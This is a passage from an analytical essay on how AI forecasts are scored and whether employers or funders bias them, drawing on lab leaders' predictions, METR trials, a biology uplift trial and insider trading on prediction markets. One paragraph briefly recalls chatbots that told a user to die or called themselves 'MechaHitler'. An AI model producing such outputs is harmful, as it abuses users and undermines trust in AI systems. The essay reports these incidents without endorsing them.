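The deadline for Amodei's prediction was 10 September 2025. That month he said that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* collects these statements and disputes them. Its author, who works on AI safety and had spoken privately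 with Anthropic employees, estimated that AI wrote about half of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase.

Anthropic later published firmer figures. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged lines of code as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes Anthropic's amended share prospectus, which attributes over 90% of code contributions in September 2026 to Claude.

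The prospectus gives September's figure but not when the share passed 90%, and "contributions" may not mean the same as merged lines. If the two measures are similar, the forecast probably came true between May and September 2026, eight to twelve months after the deadline. Amodei expected progress too soon, an error consistent with a lab's interests. But someone who expected Claude's share to stay below half until 2030 would have made a much larger error, and would still have been marked right under yes-or-no scoring at the deadline.

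The share of code is also a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. An engineer could therefore write four times as much by hand as in 2024 and still account for less than 10% of the total.

### From a sentence to a score

If an analyst scores Amodei's prediction as a yes-or-no question that closed on 10 September 2025, the answer depends on what counts as "the code".

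| Meaning of "the code" | AI's share, near the deadline | Did AI write 90%? |
|---|---|---|
| All code, at every company | 20% to 40% at most businesses other than Anthropic | No |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | No |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | Unclear |
| Code merged by some teams at Anthropic | About 90% | Yes |

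The first row uses *Fortune*'s figure from January 2026, and the others use Redwood Research's estimates from October 2025. Amodei was talking about programming in general, so the first row reflects the most natural reading of his forecast. Redwood's author judged the forecast by Anthropic's code alone, calling this charitable, and still found it probably false. *Fortune* called it largely true of Anthropic but wrong about code overall. *2025 in AI predictions* rated it "False in the relevant sense", on the grounds that line count is not a relevant measure.

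The analyst also has to supply a probability. Redwood's author takes the middle of "three to six months", four and a half months, as Amodei's median. That puts somewhat more than half of Amodei's probability before the deadline, and the author uses 65%. If the answer is no, the Brier score is 0.42. An analyst who reads "I think we'll be there" as 90% would get a score of 0.81 if the answer is no and 0.01 if it is yes. The claim about twelve months is even harder to convert to a probability, because "may" could mean almost any probability.

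Allowing for lateness can also change whether a forecast is scored as correct. Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". He was describing several years of progress, but the code forecast would be scored as correct if given the same margin.

Scorers have interests of their own. Redwood's author had expected the forecast to fail, and estimates scoring a little over one bit better than Amodei. A one-bit lead means having given twice the probability to what happened, so the estimate implies that the author gave "no" just over 70%, against Amodei's 35%. The author admits that this is a guess about a forecast never written down in full.

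Whether a forecast counts as correct can also depend on how reliable the scorer requires a model to be. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast by Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, that models would work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026. By February 2026, METR estimated that one of Anthropic's models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a person 12 hours. At 80% reliability, the longest tasks in May were those that take a person 3.1 hours. Schrittwieser's forecast was therefore correct at 50% reliability but much too optimistic at 80%.

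### How *AI 2027* graded itself

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progress through 2027 in enough detail to check. The group's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means events kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means they moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65.

In the scenario, the best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. This safety group therefore overestimated progress on one benchmark and slightly underestimated revenue, as did forecasters in the AI Digest survey that year.

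The 0.65 depends on how the graders combined their results. They averaged within each category first so that computing power, which accounted for seven of the 15 predictions and mostly kept pace, would not dominate. Their reason is sensible, and the choice made their own scenario look less accurate. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 0.75, and their median is 0.84.

Other grades depended on what the group was taken to have predicted. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph the group first published. That graph contained an error, and growth was 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the underlying model. The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research is weaker evidence, because the graders had to estimate the outcome as well as the forecast. They found progress behind schedule mainly because they had lowered their estimate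 of the speed-up at the start of 2025.

A scenario may differ from what its authors think most likely. *AI 2027* has AI taking over all coding work early in 2027, but its authors' rough median for a superhuman AI coder was 2028. The AI Futures Project calculated that progress at 0.65 times the scenario's pace would delay full coding automation to late 2027, or to mid-2028 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. Both dates are close to the authors' median, so treating the scenario as their forecast would greatly exaggerate their error.

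One prediction went against the safety group's supposed interest in alarm. The scenario predicted that by late 2025 there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. xAI's chatbot Grok later called itself "MechaHitler", which the graders list as a possible counterexample. If it counts, the group's prediction was too reassuring. However, a footnote in the scenario excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoke, and Grok's was partly provoked.

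### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts and her change of employer

Ajeya Cotra led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy and then moved to METR. People who forecast under two employers are useful for this comparison because their general skill and temperament stay roughly the same.

In December 2024, Cotra entered forecasts in the AI Digest survey. She reviewed them in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She forecast $17 billion in revenue for the three AI companies, far below the outcome of about $30.5 billion. She had multiplied the survey's outdated starting figure by about 3.8. Multiplying the corrected figure by the same amount would have given about $24 billion.

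Her software forecast for 2026 erred in the other direction. On 14 January she predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete half the time by the end of the year, and her median was 24 hours. In February, with METR's estimate already at about 12 hours, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that her forecast looked much too conservative and that she now expected over 100 hours. She disclosed there that she worked at METR.

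Her capability forecasts therefore went from too high to too low at around the time she changed employers. But AI progress also sped up between the two sets of forecasts, which is enough to explain the reversal. Separating the two causes would require forecasts from many people who changed jobs at different times. It would also require exact dates, since she made her January forecasts so close to the move.

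METR, her new employer, measures the outcome of the time-horizon question, and it had only 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours. The 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If AI improves fast enough, METR may be unable to measure it, and the question could not be scored. The forecasters who expected the most progress would then get no credit for being right.

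Cotra also chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. She reviewed all ten as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Task at about 80% | Status | Task at about 20% | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
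| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Nearly | Make a film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

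AI had proved new theorems by then, but several people told Cotra that it could not yet explain them well enough to write the paper alone. She decided that AI had beaten the forecast "in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics.

If the year had ended that day, a generous judge who accepted the birthday party and the mathematics paper would have counted five successes in ten. Cotra's average forecast was 50%, so her mean signed error would have been zero. A strict judge who rejected both would have counted three successes, for a mean signed error of +20 points. Her Brier score would have been 0.16 either way. A scorer's discretion can thus create or remove a slant without changing the measured accuracy.

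Cotra concluded that the milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she did both of her reviews early, after striking news about AI. In August, a success could already show that a forecast was too low, but a task AI hadn't yet managed couldn't show that a forecast was too high, because AI might still manage it by December. Reviews like these will tend to find underestimates, for the same reason that early resolutions distort Metaculus's record.

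She also used two AI models, Fable and Sol, to help with the judging. Their verdicts on the birthday party differed, and Fable's was that it had probably happened but nobody had documented it. Anthropic makes Fable and OpenAI makes Sol, so a study that used them as judges would rely on the frontier labs' own products to assess AI progress.

### A sceptical academic

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, is well known for doubting large language models. He has also founded AI companies, so "academic" only partly describes him. In 2025 he predicted that by the end of the year no single AI system would solve more than four of the tasks listed in his bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Marcus said he "wouldn't be shocked" if AI reliably solved none.

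*2025 in AI predictions* marks Marcus's forecast as correct, finding that AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task but not any four of the tasks. His forecast is easier to score than Amodei's because he named a threshold and a date. But its being correct shows less about his slant than it seems to, because he could have overestimated AI and still been right, for example if he privately expected it to solve two tasks and it solved one. He also gave no probability, and predicting that nothing dramatic will happen within months is usually safe.

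Scoring his forecast for 2026, that humanoid robots for the home would be "all demo and very little product", depends far more on the judge's interpretation. The other academics' forecasts in the collection are mostly about events too far in the future to score. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, thinks that "real AI" is about five years away and will lead to human extinction. Andrew Ng, who teaches at Stanford and runs an AI investment fund, thinks human-level AI is decades away. These two views differ so much that their average would be of little use as a summary of what academics think.

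### An investor's scorecard

The annual *State of AI Report* has the longest graded record of these examples. Its author, Nathan Benaich of Air Street Capital, has invested in AI companies since 2013 (Benaich, 2026, *State of AI Report 2026*). Each edition includes about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions since 2018. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

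Benaich's predictions have no stated probabilities, so their hit rate doesn't show whether he is overconfident. His forecasts were 22 points too high on the strict count if he meant each one as a 70% chance, but about right if he meant 50%. The report describes most of its predictions as unlikely events, chosen because predicting that nothing unusual will happen would score well but be uninformative.

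That choice also affects the direction of the misses. A prediction that something will happen within a year usually fails because the event doesn't happen in time. The 2023 edition, for instance, predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, which was too early. In one miss in the other direction, Benaich expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off, but it more than doubled, from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. The record therefore leans towards predicting too much too soon, but the format would produce that lean whoever employed the forecaster.

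Benaich's team grades its own predictions and publishes a reason for each verdict, so outsiders can check them. Some of the verdicts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) are generous:

- The 2021 edition predicted that a small model would match the best score on an image recognition test, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model that earned the "hit" scored 89.53% with about a fifth.
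- A prediction that authorities would investigate an AI media company over the 2024 US election earned a "partial", with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time."
- The 2022 edition predicted more than $100 million of investment in dedicated AI alignment organisations. It earned a "hit" because Anthropic raised up to $4 billion. Anyone who classifies Anthropic as a frontier lab, as a comparison by employer would, needs different evidence for that verdict.

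The latest grades depend most on how partial hits are counted. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were hits and five were partial hits, so the score is 20% if only full hits count and 45% if partial hits get half credit.

An outside scorer isn't necessarily stricter. The AI Prophecy Index, a website that uses AI to help assess predictions, tracks those of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an AI investment firm. He predicted that big technology companies would reach $100 billion in annual AI revenue by mid-2026. The site marks this as confirmed because Amazon, Microsoft and Google together earned more than $270 billion from cloud computing, though it notes that the companies don't report AI revenue separately. Much of that cloud revenue comes from ordinary storage and computing.

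### Which predictions people remember

*2025 in AI predictions* includes twelve predictions about 2025. Its author judged one correct, one partly correct and ten false, including those rated "mostly" or "likely" false. Nine of the ten overestimated how capable or dangerous AI would be. Only one included a probability, 60% that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

The AI Digest survey covered the same year, and its median forecasts were mostly too low or close to correct. The difference probably comes largely from how the forecasts were gathered. The survey's scores cover everyone who answered, while the collection's author calls it a convenience sample and warns that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI.

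Selective quotation alone can produce a large error. Suppose 100 people make unbiased forecasts of a benchmark score, and their forecasts form a bell curve around the true result of 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If journalists quote only the ten highest, the quoted forecasts will average about 68%.

Critics add a second selection effect. Suppose lab leaders make 100 predictions and get half of them right. A critic who notices 40 of the 50 misses but only 10 of the 50 hits will report that they are right 20% of the time. Forecasters can likewise favor their own hits. The State of AI Report has a page of its most notable successful predictions, although it prints the full tally beside them. If a reader compared a critic's list of lab leaders' predictions with an investor's list of their own, the difference in accuracy would mostly reflect who compiled the lists.

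### Choosing the speakers first

To make a fair comparison, researchers would choose the speakers and sources before looking at the outcomes. They might include the chief executives and chief scientists of five named labs, the directors of ten safety groups, the most cited professors in several fields and the partners of ten investment funds. They would search the same kinds of source over the same months for each person and keep every statement with a date, including unremarkable ones. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* suggests automating this for about 100 prominent people. If a chief executive repeats a forecast in twelve interviews, it should count once.

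One team would then write the resolution rules and convert words such as "will", "probably" and "may" into probabilities using a table fixed in advance. The results should be recalculated with at least one other table to check whether they depend on the choice of table. Two judges would separately resolve each question without seeing the speaker's name or employer, and the study would report how often they disagreed.

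Hiding affiliations would have affected how Amodei's forecast was scored. Redwood's author could read "the code" as Anthropic's code only because everyone knew who was speaking. A judge who saw only the sentence would almost certainly have taken it to mean code in general and scored the forecast as clearly wrong. Other speakers rarely get such a charitable reading.

Judges will still recognise famous quotations, and AI judges may have seen both the quotation and the argument about it in training. It helps to paraphrase the quotations and recruit judges who don't follow AI news. Future predictions are easier to score, because the team can write the rules before anyone knows the answer. Even a careful study would have few speakers in each group, and many of their predictions would concern the same few years of AI progress.

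## Forecasts of trial results on productivity and biological risk

A forecast of an experiment's result needs much less interpretation than a public prediction. The researchers have already defined the outcome, the result usually arrives within months, and everyone forecasts the same quantity. In a randomised trial, researchers assign access to AI at random, so an AI company has less influence over the result than over its own risk ratings.

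Researchers have collected forecasts for at least two such trials, one on software development and one on laboratory biology. The two are useful together because a frontier lab would want AI to make programmers much faster but not to help anyone make a virus.

### METR's trial of software developers

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). Sixteen developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, and the tasks where AI was allowed took 19% longer.

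| Who made the estimate | People | Estimated change in completion time | Distance from the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 34 | 39% shorter | 58 points |
| Machine learning experts | 54 | 38% shorter | 57 points |
| The developers, before each task | 16 | 24% shorter | 43 points |
| The developers, after the trial | 16 | 20% shorter | 39 points |

Every group overestimated how useful AI would be. The trial was small, but its 95% confidence interval was that tasks took 2% to 39% longer with AI, so chance can't explain errors this large.

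The economists were mostly academics and doctoral students, and their average forecast was almost the same as the machine learning experts', so people outside the labs clearly make this mistake too. Some of the machine learning experts came from frontier labs and others from leading universities, but Becker and colleagues report them as one group. Their average could therefore hide a gap between lab staff and academics, though METR could presumably separate the two.

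The experts may have trusted the published evidence. Two earlier experiments using artificial coding tasks had found savings of 56% and 21%, which average 38.5%. METR's developers worked on large, mature projects that they knew far better than any AI model did, and they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The experts had read a description of the projects before forecasting, but they seem to have underestimated how much this would matter.

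The developers could tell which tasks would take longer and where AI would be most useful. For tasks with AI, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64, and AI caused no slowdown on the third of tasks where they expected it to help most. But they were wrong about whether AI helped on average, and ranking forecasters by correlation would not have revealed this bias.

METR's payments could reward experts for misreporting what they expected, a flaw that a study of affiliation should avoid. The experts forecast the average time without AI divided by the average time with AI, so an answer of 2 meant that AI would halve the time. Most could earn $50 × (1 − error²), with a minimum of zero. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the ratio is 1 and a 40% chance that it is 4. Without the minimum, her best answer would be her average, 2.2. With the minimum, 2.2 earns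 nothing in either case, because both errors are larger than 1, while an answer of 1 gives her a 60% chance of $50. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is improper and say they chose it for simplicity.

### METR's later results

The experts' forecasts look less wrong with newer tools. METR began a second trial in August 2025 (METR 2026). Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. A forecast of 38% less time was off by 57 percentage points in the first trial, but it lies at the edge of the interval for the returning developers in the second.

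METR considers these results unreliable and the true benefit probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks most likely to show a large benefit. A forecast of a large benefit would have scored badly against these results, even if it was right about AI's true effect.

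A survey by METR (2026) includes a rare comparison by employer. METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work, and the median answers to three versions of the question were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any subgroup. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff knew about the first trial, in which developers had overestimated how much AI helped them. The staff may also have overcorrected, or may do work that AI helps with less. None of these explanations involves money, so a gap between employers isn't necessarily a sign of financial interest. The survey has no measured outcome to compare the estimates with, so it can't show whose were right.

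METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of the second trial's problems, because nobody had to work without AI or could hold back tasks. Everyone worked on the same task, speeding up a program that fine-tunes an AI model, with either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. But the pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show how much time AI saves overall.

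### Biological risk, and two misses in opposite directions

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. It asked them when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Both groups gave dates years after AI had done so. This was a reassurance error, like the AI Digest respondents' low forecast for OpenAI's biological risk rating, and Epoch AI notes the resemblance.

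A high score on a written test doesn't show that AI can help a beginner in a laboratory. The non-profit Active Site tested this directly in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to complete tasks that model making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use leading AI models without the usual safety filters. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, as did five of the 76 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

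The Forecasting Research Institute also recorded forecasts of this trial before the results were known. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The table also includes the success rates that Active Site assumed when it decided how many people to recruit.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | With AI divided by without |
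|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Median superforecaster | 8.2% | 16.2% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All three groups made an alarm error by expecting far more people to succeed with AI than did. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If the true success rate with AI had been 16.2%, as the median superforecaster expected, the probability of four or fewer successes among the 77 participants would have been only about 0.3%.

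It is less clear which group was most wrong about AI's effect. The superforecasters came closest on both success rates, but they expected AI to double the rate, while the virologists expected it to add only a third. These ratios are rough because each divides one median by another. The virologists' main mistake was to expect beginners to do well even without AI. Because so few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the results of all five of the trial's tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied success on the core tasks by about 1.3 (95% range 0.7 to 2.35), which is closest to the virologists' forecast.

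Comparing forecasts by employer can mislead if the forecasts cover only the participants who use AI. If safety researchers forecast a 40% success rate for that group and lab staff forecast 15%, the safety researchers would look alarmist about AI, but they might only expect more beginners to succeed even without it. Forecasts for both groups in the trial would show which explanation is right.

The trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5% to over 17%.

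Experts and superforecasters underestimated how well AI would do on a written test and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. A general tendency to exaggerate or play down the danger can't easily explain both errors. Perhaps the forecasters expected too close a link between knowing what to do and being able to do it.

Neither biology study reports forecasts by the forecaster's employer or funder. The trial's disclosed funders include the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Each had one representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design. These funders might well have preferred different results. The staff who judged whether participants had succeeded didn't know who had used AI.

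### How to collect forecasts by affiliation before a trial ends

When the organisers of a future trial collect forecasts, they could ask forecasters for their employer, funders and role. They should also ask forecasters whether they have helped with the trial. Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help with their study's design and operations, and such people may know things that other forecasters don't. The expert panel LEAP already includes lab employees and records their affiliation, so the organisers could put their questions in one of its surveys.

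Forecasts should close before anyone outside the trial can learn the results. This is easier when the investigators don't know the results either. Active Site kept its investigators and analysts from knowing who had used AI until they had registered their analysis plan. With that arrangement, organisers can safely collect forecasts even after the last laboratory session.

The organisers should ask forecasters for the success rates with and without AI. Success rates also solve METR's payment problem. They lie between 0 and 1, so the squared error can't exceed 1 and a payment of $50 × (1 − error²) can't fall below zero. The rule therefore needs no minimum payment and stays proper. The organisers should also decide beforehand whether to pay forecasters if many participants drop out, as happened in METR's second trial.

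Forecasters can also state in advance how each possible result would change their view of the danger. Parry and colleagues asked for this, then surveyed 65 of the 77 forecasters again after telling them the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. If the institute knew their employers, it could check whether each group revised its estimates as it had said it would. If safety researchers had said that a result like this one would halve their estimate but then left it unchanged, that would be better evidence of motivated reasoning than one bad forecast.

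The institute's two biology surveys suggest that such promises are worth checking. In the first, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities, including the one measured by the virology test. In the second, after AI had passed that test, the median forecast for a similar event was still about 0.3%. But the surveys had different samples, so this doesn't show that anyone failed to update.

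Some errors may have nothing to do with AI. Hong and colleagues cite research on 100 social science projects in which forecasters, on average, overestimated the effects of experiments. The forecasts for both AI trials fit that pattern. To account for this, organisers could have the same people forecast a few trials that don't involve AI, such as a test of a tutoring programme. If lab staff overestimate the benefits of tutoring as much as those of coding tools, their employer's interest in AI probably doesn't explain the errors.

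The number of forecasters matters as well. The median virologist's forecast for success with AI was 20 points above the median for everyone else, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). A study would need roughly four times as many people in both groups to detect a gap half that size between lab staff and others. It would also need several trials, because each supplies only one result.

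Repeating the biology trial with newer models would be a good opportunity to try scoring forecasts by the forecaster's employer and funder. After seeing the 2025 results, the institute's forecasters predicted what a repeat would find, and their median forecasts for the success rate with AI were 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The institute could still ask them where they worked and who funded them when they made those forecasts.

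## What could explain a gap between groups, and a study that could tell

None of the sources of forecasts described so far combines known employers and funders with many resolved questions about harm.

| Source | Who took part | Employer and funder | AI questions | Incentives | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (2022) | 169 people, about half of them superforecasters | Not in the published results | Mostly capability, among those resolved | Rewards for accuracy and useful reasoning | 38 on all subjects, including four main AI outcomes |
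| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 339 experts, 60 superforecasters, about 1,400 members of the public | Main employer recorded; funder only within a broad effective altruism label | Capability, adoption, incidents, jobs | $2,000 a year for experts, plus accuracy prizes | Few so far |
| AI Digest survey of 2025 | 421 volunteers | Not recorded | Capability, revenue, public opinion, OpenAI's risk ratings | A leaderboard | 10 of 11 |
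| Metaculus | Anyone, mostly under pseudonyms | Only if users choose to state it | All classes, but little on harm | Leaderboards, medals, some cash prizes | 152 in the 2023 review |
| Public predictions | Lab leaders, safety researchers, academics, investors | Employer easy to look up | Mostly capability | Publicity, with no reward for accuracy | 69 in the longest record |
| Forecasts of two randomised trials | 104 people for METR's trial, 77 for the biology trial | Not reported | Productivity, biological risk | Up to $50 for accuracy for most of METR's experts | One main result per trial |

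Even with better data, a gap between groups wouldn't prove bias, which here means that an employer's or funder's interest changes what a forecaster believes. Lab staff may know things that outsiders don't, or help decide the outcome. Labs and safety groups may hire people who already agree with them. One group may have more forecasting experience, or its members may say things in public that they don't believe.

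Someone who only wants to correct next year's forecasts can mostly ignore the cause of a gap. If lab staff's forecasts of incidents are reliably 10 points too low, adding 10 points is sensible whatever the reason. The cause matters more to someone deciding who should fund forecasting, or whether to keep trusting a forecaster who has just joined a lab.

### Inside information

People use prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi to buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Some lab employees appear to have traded on these markets using what they learned at work. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, which quotes a report by *WIRED*, describes an internal message in early 2026 announcing that OpenAI had fired someone for using its confidential information on such markets, which its policies forbid.

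The same report cites the data company Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI events since March 2023. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 accounts with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* describes four accounts that together made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December.

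The accounts are pseudonymous, so their owners could be employees, employees' friends or outsiders who noticed public clues. Anyone who searches a large market for suspicious wins will find some that were just luck. The dismissal is stronger evidence, but it concerns one person.

In a similar case, prosecutors have charged a Google engineer who they allege made about $1.2 million on Polymarket using Google's confidential data (*Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, press release, US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, May 2026). In September, the engineer's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the charges, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

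The bets in that case were on which people Google's users searched for most, not on AI. But Gizmodo reports that the same account had earlier made over $150,000 betting on the launch date of Google's Gemini 3.0 model. Google said the engineer used a tool available to all employees, according to ABC News' *Google information security engineer charged with using inside information to make $1M* (2026). If so, job titles are a poor guide to who has inside information, and a study can't remove its effect by excluding research staff.

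Inside information should make forecasts more accurate, while bias should usually make them less accurate. For example, an employee who knows that the next model is disappointing will correctly forecast a low score, while one who overrates the lab will forecast a score that is too high.

To separate inside information from bias, a study could ask each lab's staff to forecast questions about their own lab's models and rivals' models. Michaely and Womack made a similar comparison between banks' recommendations for their own clients and for other banks' clients. If inside information explains a lab's good scores, its staff should do better than outsiders on their own lab's models but not on rivals'. If the staff are biased, their forecasts should be too favourable to their own lab. Both could be true at once, so the study would need signed error as well as Brier scores.

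The time horizon provides another check, because an advantage from inside information should shrink as the forecast period gets longer. The suspicious bets came hours or days before the event, when many employees would know the plan, but fewer people can know what a model will score 18 months from now.

### The markets' new rules

Polymarket and Kalshi once courted people with inside information because their bets made prices more informative, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Both companies tightened their rules on 23 March 2026, after guidance from the US regulator of these markets. The law firm Venable's *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny* (2026) says that Polymarket now forbids trades by people who can influence the outcome and trades that breach a duty of confidence, even if the trader got the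 information secondhand. Bloomberg's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) reports that the changes cover both Polymarket's American exchange and its offshore one, where most of its trading happens.

In June 2026 Kalshi began to collect traders' employment details in markets with a high risk of insider trading or manipulation, and product releases are among the risks it considers. Metaculus lacks such a record of employers, but Kalshi uses its record to keep presumptive insiders out. Sweet (2026), in *Kalshi to collect employment info from customers trading in some high-risk markets*, reports that the ban applies to the particular market where someone is an insider. An OpenAI employee might therefore still be able to trade on a Google release but not on an OpenAI one. Kalshi's data would then lack employees' forecasts about their own lab's models, which a study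 would need to compare with their forecasts about rivals' models.

The rules also cause a problem for paid forecasting panels. A lab employee who wins a prize for accurately forecasting the lab's next release might be using confidential information for personal gain, which OpenAI prohibits. A study could pay participants a flat fee to answer questions about their own employer and keep accuracy prizes for the rest. Participants would then have less reason to try hard on the own-employer questions, so the study should also pay a flat fee for some questions about rivals. Otherwise, any difference between answers about employers and answers about rivals could come from the payment.

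### Control over outcomes and release dates

An employee who has a say in a release date or a model's risk rating can forecast it accurately without being a good forecaster. METR's tests can help separate this control from knowledge, because a lab's staff may have a good idea how their model will do, but METR measures the result. Control is an unlikely explanation if lab staff forecast METR's results well, and a likely one if they do well only on release dates and the company's own ratings.

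Kalshi's system for assessing new markets assigns a lower risk to outcomes that depend on physical measurements or broad, decentralised processes, and a higher risk to those that one person or an opaque group can decide. Researchers could rate every AI question the same way before anyone forecasts, then check whether the lab staff's advantage grows with the rating. An employer's bias should still be visible on questions that the employer can't decide, such as whether a court will hold an AI company liable for an injury.

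Release dates can also affect questions that aren't about releases. Suppose a lab has a model that scores 90% on a benchmark, but releases it on 5 January instead of 20 December, so the best public score at the end of the year is 80%. Someone who forecast 88% is 8 points too high, even though the lab had already built a better model than they expected. If academics forecast 78% because they expected slow progress, they look more accurate than they were. Asking about several dates, such as the end of each quarter, would reduce the effect of any single delay.

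### Hiring, and forecasting experience

People who expect powerful AI soon may be more likely to apply to a frontier lab, and people who fear it may be more likely to apply to a safety group. The staff of both would then have distinctive forecasts even if their employers never influenced them. A funder can also select people, as Open Philanthropy did when it helped choose the concerned participants for the 2023 project on AI risk.

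Comparing forecasts from before and after a job change can separate the effect of whom labs hire from the effect of working there. Suppose academics who moved to labs had given an average forecast of 60% on capability questions a year earlier, while those who stayed gave 50%. After the move, the averages on similar questions were 63% and 51%. The gap was 10 points before anyone joined a lab and 12 points after, so at most two points came from the new job, and inside information could account for those.

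The forecasts people made before joining a lab should be from at least a year before the move, because someone who hopes to work at a lab may start to think or talk like its staff before applying. People who leave a lab are also useful to study. If their forecasts of harm rise afterward, the job may have kept those forecasts low, but they may also have left because they had become worried.

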